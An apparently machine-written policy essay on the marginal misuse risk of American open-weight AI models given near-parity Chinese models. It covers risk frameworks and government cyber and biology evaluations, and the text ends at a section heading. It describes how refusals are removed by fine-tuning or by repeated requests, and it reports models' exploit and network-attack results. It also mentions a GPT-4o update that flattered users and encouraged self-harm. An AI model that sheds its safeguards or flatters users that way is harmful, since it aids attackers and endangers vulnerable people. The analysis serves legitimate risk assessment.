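# Marginal proliferation risk of American open-weight AI models when Chinese open models are near parity

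## What marginal risk means for an open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. During 2025 and 2026, several American companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, released such models when Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were already giving away models that were often as capable or more so. Critics of open release worry about proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them. If someone who wants to break into a company's network can already download a Chinese model that is good at helping with that, the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable American model depends on what it would add.

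The marginal risk of an open-weight release is the risk that exists with the release minus the risk that would exist without it. If a Chinese open model is near parity, an American release may add no risk. But this is true only if the two models are equally good at breaking into networks, regardless of how they compare at mathematics, and it takes the Chinese model's availability for granted.

### What the developer hands over

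A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts over a huge body of examples until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They are most of what the developer paid for. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending and can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to the developer's service or a partner's. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly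 matters for misuse, which requires only the weights.

Nobody can recall an open model's files after release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still find one that someone has stored or rehosted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI cases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model but cannot make users switch to it.

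Releasing the weights also removes most of the safeguards against misuse that a closed model has. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, check who its customers are and ban accounts. These measures all depend on traffic passing through the developer's servers. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model privately can leave them off.

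The model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but they are not hard to remove. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on a small number of harmful examples, and can even get the model to write those examples. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Other attackers don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

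Some obstacles remain. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open models to sit mainly with well-resourced actors. They also rate the filtering of hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences available, since a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. (The user can still feed the missing information back in while using the model.)

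The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends on the most that a capable adversary could get out of its weights, and the released version's refusals are weak evidence of that. Evaluators have to apply this standard to both models in a comparison. Otherwise, an American model with its refusals intact will look harmless next to a Chinese model without them, even though the difference will vanish within days of release.

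### Where the idea came from

Marginal risk entered the AI debate when critics questioned the evidence that open models were dangerous. By 2023 researchers were warning that these models could help people make bioweapons, run scams and spread disinformation, and sceptics replied that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that an early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged practitioners to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a procedure for assessing risk. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with a stake in open models.

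The procedure has six steps, which the analyst repeats for each kind of misuse. One of their own worked cases was the use of AI to find security holes in software automatically:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and would use a model differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit.
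3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Here these included layered security, patching, and bounties for people who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They added that a closed model's monitors might miss such use too, because defenders make the same requests.
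5. Ask how hard the new risk would be to defend against. Defenders could use the same models, and researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a well-known fuzzing tool.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. When they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they called the marginal risk considerable and the plausible defences hard. Photoshop and face-swapping tools had existed for years, but open image models let non-experts produce such pictures of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone, and there were documented victims.

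They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six, taken alone, showed that open models had increased the risk, though they stressed that this does not make the studies wrong. They did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

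The cybersecurity verdict applies only to the models of its time, because it relied on assumptions in the sixth step that are now out of date. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The six steps are still usable, but they need to be repeated for each generation of models.

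### The NTIA report of 2024

The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published in July 2024. That report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk already posed by search engines, other existing technology and smaller AI models. And it had to come from future releases "over and above" the open weights already in circulation.

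The third condition is the most directly relevant to an American release when Chinese models are strong. NTIA included it because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released, since released models cannot be recalled. The agency also warned that if other countries capable of building such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended monitoring, including tracking how long capabilities take to reach open models after they appear in leading closed ones. It acknowledged that monitoring might produce the evidence for withholding a model only after the model had been released, because most research examines models that are already out.

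Comparisons of this kind can become outdated quickly. In 2024 NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave any uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons compared with what was on the internet. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using a model. During 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the models gave uplift, but it means the developers could no longer make NTIA's claim.

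President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. That July his administration encouraged open-weight releases in *America's AI Action Plan*, saying they help innovation and research and have geostrategic value. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lets developers decide whether to release a model openly and says the federal government should create "a supportive environment for open models".

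### How the baseline changes the answer

A release is compared against a baseline, which is the models and other tools already available. An example with invented numbers shows how much marginal risk depends on that baseline. Suppose risk is the expected number of successful attacks of one kind per year, and attackers always use the best tool they can get. With web search alone, the number is 2. Closed models raise it to 5, since some attackers get past the safeguards. The best existing open model raises it to 9. A company then releases a new open model that would raise it to 10.

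| Tools assumed to be available already | Attacks without the release | Attacks with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Web search and closed models | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Web search, closed models and existing open models | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The new model is the same in every row. An opponent of the release can truthfully say that it makes five times as many attacks possible as web search does, and the company that it adds one attack to the nine already possible. The first figure describes what AI contributes compared with having none. The middle row describes what the release would add if nobody had published a comparable open model. The last row is the right one for deciding on this release in the world as it is. NTIA's three conditions support the same choice, because a risk that fails any one comparison is excluded.

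Under the best-tool assumption, marginal risk is the new model's figure minus the best existing figure, or zero if the new model is no better. An American model that only equals the leading Chinese one therefore adds nothing in this example. Real attackers also care about price, size and convenience, so the true marginal risk may not be exactly zero. A company's marginal risk depends partly on what its competitors did before it. If the Chinese developers had published nothing, closed models would have been the best existing tool, and the same American model would have added 4 attacks (its 9 minus the 5 that closed models already allow).

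Marginal risk also depends on the domain. The open model that is best at hacking may be weak at virology, and a new model can trail existing open models in one and lead them in the other. A claim of "near parity" between American and Chinese open models therefore means little unless it specifies the domain.

Absolute risk, the total risk a model poses regardless of what else is available, is 10 attacks a year in every row. If that is more than a society can bear, the low figure in the last column doesn't make it acceptable, and blocking the release would still leave 9. NTIA likewise said that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Marginal risk is more useful for judging what withholding one model would achieve, and absolute risk for deciding how much to spend on defences. Absolute risk can also rise over a series of releases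 that each add little.

Nobody observes the world without the release, and analysts disagree about what to assume it contains. Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can mislead for this reason, since comparisons need a shared counterfactual baseline that is often difficult to establish. The choice of baseline also affects safety precautions. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models, and they scale the precautions to its distance from the closed frontier, with intensive testing and outside audits for a model that surpasses the best closed ones and lighter measures for one well below them. But a model well below that frontier could still be far better than anything else available for download. The best closed models may be more capable, but their safeguards stop some of the people who would misuse them, so an open model of equal capability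 can pose more risk. Tse and colleagues partly account for this by setting lower danger thresholds for open models and recommending worst-case tests with the safeguards removed. Still, for someone choosing among downloadable models, the comparison that matters is with the best open model already available in the relevant domain, and since 2025 that model has often been Chinese.

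## The Chinese open models against which American releases are compared

Since January 2025, the most capable open-weight model has usually come from a Chinese company, though seldom from the same one for more than a few months. The baseline for an American release in August 2025 was therefore different from the baseline in July 2026, and anyone who claims that a release added nothing needs to name the Chinese model they are comparing it with. Most public rankings compare these models on general ability. Good tests of hacking ability exist for only a few of them, and there is even less evidence on biology.

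### The open frontier from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. According to the online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best open model in December 2024 was V3, from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, and it had only just matched a closed model released almost ten months earlier. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia then suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

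Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 the same month. By September, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July and Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. The US government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

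The size of the Chinese lead among open models at the end of 2025 depends on the measure. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the 4 December rankings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. Kimi K2 Thinking shared first place among open models with GLM-4.6, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Twenty-two Chinese models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and no Llama model made the top 25. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations, only three of the Chinese models in Meinhardt and colleagues' table scored higher than gpt-oss-120b.

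The lead changed hands faster in 2026. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April, according to the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later and published its weights on 27 July. Xinhua reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and the model matched Kimi K3's score of 60, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

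Xiaomi, which makes consumer electronics and electric cars, took first place among open models on 21 September with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It scored 46, but Franzen (2026) notes in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that this was on the index's latest scoring method, so the score is not comparable with the 60 of a month earlier. Moonshot regained the lead with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October. Meta and the American start-up Reflection also released open models that month. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). No open model had previously come so close to the top score. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

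Most of the popular open models on Hugging Face are Chinese, according to the company's autumn 2026 review. Hugging Face estimates that leading open models match closed ones on some benchmarks after 2 to 5 months, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

### Why general parity does not settle the matter

An index of this kind averages over knowledge, reasoning, coding and the ability to carry out tasks with tools, so it can hide a large difference in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and compared it with three closed American models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

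| Domain | Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On mathematics and science, GLM-5.2 scored within about four points of all three. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. This is partly because the easier tests can't separate a strong model from a stronger one when every model gets more than 90% of the questions right. The tasks also differ, since GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas a model on ExploitBench has up to 300 messages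 in which to write code, run it and try again if it fails.

Public tests also tend to make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, plausibly because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models to well-known tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

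CAISI also boils each model's results down to one number, using a method from exam research called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

so that a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. With a single θ, a model that is better at one question has to be better at every question, which leaves no way to describe a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking. CAISI therefore gets more informative results for this purpose by fitting the cyber tests separately, which it does.

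The overall fit placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months before it, and the cyber fit placed it level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the frontier by less time in hacking than overall, despite the wide gaps in the last two rows of the table. The short lag and the wide gaps can both be right because closed models improved abruptly at hacking in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, so a lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in capability.

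### The UK study of the cyber lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI measured specific skills with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, breaking cryptography, or reverse-engineering a program. It rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed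 models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Real intrusions need many such skills in sequence, so AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

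AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months based on these results. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' list prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to take programs apart, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

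AISI is more confident in its results on the narrow tasks than on the network attack, because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls at step 11 lacks the hacking skill for step 12 or has failed to keep track of a long plan. The simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, since it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker would make that effort, so the true baseline in July 2026 was probably a little higher than AISI's figures.

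The security firm Irregular reached much the same conclusion in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 overall, but the model solved none of the long tasks in Irregular's two sets. It often completed the reconnaissance or the first break-in but failed to build on it. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets AISI's results as a sign that open models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic competes with the companies that make these models, but the long-task results are consistent with his interpretation.

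These lags measure the distance to closed models, not to the open models that form the baseline. They still matter because they limit how much an American company could add to openly available capabilities by releasing the weights of its best model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in July 2026, everyone would have had access to a jump in capability that AISI counts among the largest it has observed. AISI does not predict how long open models will take to make the same jump.

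### Kimi K3 and the joint British-American assessment

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due for release. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used two of the tests already described.

ExploitBench consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 milestones, which range from making the program crash to arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any program they like on the victim's machine. The score is the share of milestones that the model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. (CAISI's report two weeks earlier had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so small differences between the two documents mean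 little.)

The score gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 reached 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 did not achieve it either, according to The Decoder. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. On milestones, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the open model before it, but someone who needed a finished attack of this kind could not have got one from either model.

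In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and averaged only about 15 steps in the other nine. The most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. An attacker with the weights can run K3 as often as they can afford to, so one success in ten is more worrying than the average suggests, at least against a target where failed attempts go unnoticed.

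The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. They did not need to do the same for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

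### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The finding that no leading open model could finish a browser exploit soon stopped being true. On 14 August Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's results, the model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in code, but lower on other cyber tests. The company reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written 40 years ago, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

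Two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the research group Epoch AI reported that the model had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser, which users had not yet received, into working one-click exploits for six releases (*Open-weight models*, entry for 29 October 2026). Epoch tested Firefox rather than Chrome and did not use ExploitBench, so the result cannot be compared directly with Kimi K3's zero out of 41. It still means that by the autumn anyone could download a model that produced working browser exploits, so a developer who tested an American release only against K3 would have used an outdated baseline.

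Moonshot then made an argument from marginal risk itself. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

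| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

If these figures are right, the version with the hacking material would have scored about five points above the best open model, and the released version scored about five points below it. K3.1 Pro was the best open model on the general index, but DeepSeek's model was better at exploiting flaws, so choosing a baseline by general ability would have been a mistake for cyber.

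The table also shows that the precaution removed little hacking ability. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, across what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as hundreds of domains. Even without the hacking material, its score rose from 33.3% to 81%, presumably mostly because it got better at programming in general. A large gain in coding tends to bring a gain in exploitation, so general ability is some guide to hacking ability, but it is too rough to establish that two models are equally good at hacking.

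### Refusals, and the thinner evidence on biology

Biology gets much less testing. The most direct comparison comes from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which tested GLM-5.2 on both cyber and biology. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, which weakens the comparison of cyber capability.

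In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks did not help much. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the stated intent. SaferAI's tasks may have resembled these, which could explain why CAISI's results look milder. The difference hardly matters for marginal risk because the refusals can be removed, and CAISI itself describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

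On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would score well but would not help someone make a weapon. CAISI's science tests include biology but use exam-style questions, and GLM-5.2's near parity on them is the same kind of evidence that poorly predicted results on ExploitBench.

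AISI's lag study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 cover only cyber, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its study about other domains. There is no biology equivalent of "The Last Ones", where a tester can watch how far the model gets, and none of these tests measured uplift. A claim such as "GLM-5.2 is a few months behind in biology" therefore rests on one nonprofit's tests, while the same claim about cyber has support from two governments and a security firm. An American developer who wants to argue that a release adds nothing in biology has to test the Chinese models itself, because it cannot rely on published figures for them.

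## OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models in years. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both models handle only text, reason before they answer, and can search the web and run code. The larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, on tests of mathematics and coding. It runs on a single data-centre graphics chip.

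gpt-oss is the best-documented American release of the period. Alongside the weights, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and later published an account of its review. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also ran its own tests on gpt-oss as a comparison for Chinese models.

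### The questions OpenAI asked

OpenAI posed two questions before publishing the weights, one about absolute risk and one about marginal risk.

The absolute question was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber. High is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, it means a model can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for it because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area.

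In the model card, OpenAI considered marginal risk only for biology, asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues asked the same question about cyber capabilities as well, but they never compared gpt-oss with another open model in that domain. They gave comparisons with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, reasoning that the company could do little to intervene once the weights were out.

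### Malicious fine-tuning

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because determined attackers will change the model. They therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI kept the resulting versions private and described the training only in outline.

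The first part removed the refusals. Further training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its score on a general science test held up. This helpful-only variant shows what an ordinary user could get from gpt-oss once somebody else had stripped out the refusals and uploaded the result. Hundreds of stripped versions have appeared since the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

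In the second part, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as good as possible at biology or hacking, to estimate the most a skilled and well-funded group could achieve. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, since an adversary who could do that would not need gpt-oss. For biology, they trained the model to browse the web while answering specialist questions and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

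The results are an estimate, and the true ceiling could be higher. Wallace and colleagues note that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Putting that material back might not help an attacker much. OpenAI had also roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that reducing the data may not have made gpt-oss much safer, although the comparison does not test the stronger measure of removing a subject entirely.

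### How gpt-oss compared in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests to compare gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also included a version of o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, without its refusals. The model scores below are percentages from the Paper Notes summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. That summary is a third-party transcription of the study's charts and may contain small errors. The expert baselines come from the study and the model card.

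| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, full biology training, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
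| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The tacit knowledge questions are multiple-choice and cover things that people usually learn from colleagues or at the laboratory bench. The fully trained gpt-oss roughly tied with Kimi K2 on them. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, whereas the model card and the transcribed chart put o3 slightly ahead, but a one-point difference either way is too small to matter.

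**The long-form questions** cover the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Without refusals, it scored 62.5%. Even the fully trained version scored below Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528, though Wallace and colleagues attributed the differences between the open models to noise.

In **ProtocolQA**, the model reads a flawed laboratory procedure and a description of the failed result, then has to explain how to fix the procedure. The fully trained gpt-oss did slightly better than R1-0528, the best of the Chinese models on this test, but far worse than o3 and the experts.

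**TroubleshootingBench** resembles ProtocolQA, but scientists wrote its 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, so a model cannot find them online. On this test, gpt-oss had its clearest lead, which was statistically significant even for the version OpenAI released.

The fully trained gpt-oss beat the highest Chinese score by 1.1 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed it by 5.3 on the long-form questions. Its gains were therefore mainly in troubleshooting, where no open model reached the expert baseline. Those gains matter more than a few extra points on the long-form questions would, because every open model already scored more than three times the expert baseline on those questions.

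But these figures favor gpt-oss, which had web browsing and extra training that the Chinese models lacked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the worst that attackers could do with the Chinese models. With only its refusals removed, gpt-oss trails the best Chinese model on three tests and leads on TroubleshootingBench by 5.3 points, or about three questions out of 52. That lead is the best evidence that gpt-oss itself added capability beyond what the Chinese models already offered.

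SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI had no browsing version of R1, so it used Deep Research, a product of the search company Perplexity that appears to run on R1. In the Paper Notes transcription, the fully trained gpt-oss leads Perplexity's product by 3 to 5 points on three tests but trails it on virology troubleshooting, 36.4% to 44.8%. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it tested neither.

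### What the study concluded about biology

Wallace and colleagues conclude that, compared with open models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the ...". Citing the study as evidence that gpt-oss added nothing leaves out the possible small increase.

OpenAI's wording varies. Wallace and colleagues write of both a "small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" and "minimal marginal risk" in the body of the study. In the model card, OpenAI concludes that the release would not significantly advance the frontier, since an existing open model nearly matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. That is true of tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, but it is true of "most" tests only if a 4.4-point gap on ProtocolQA also counts as a near match.

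*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally ended its abstract by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference says instead that the results led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The study measured test scores, whereas harm depends on who uses a model and what else they need. Özcan and colleagues go further, writing that OpenAI found gpt-oss not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, "open-weight or closed". Wallace and colleagues did find that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 overall, but they did not compare the danger of an open model with that of a closed one behind safeguards.

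### Cyber and CAISI's independent check

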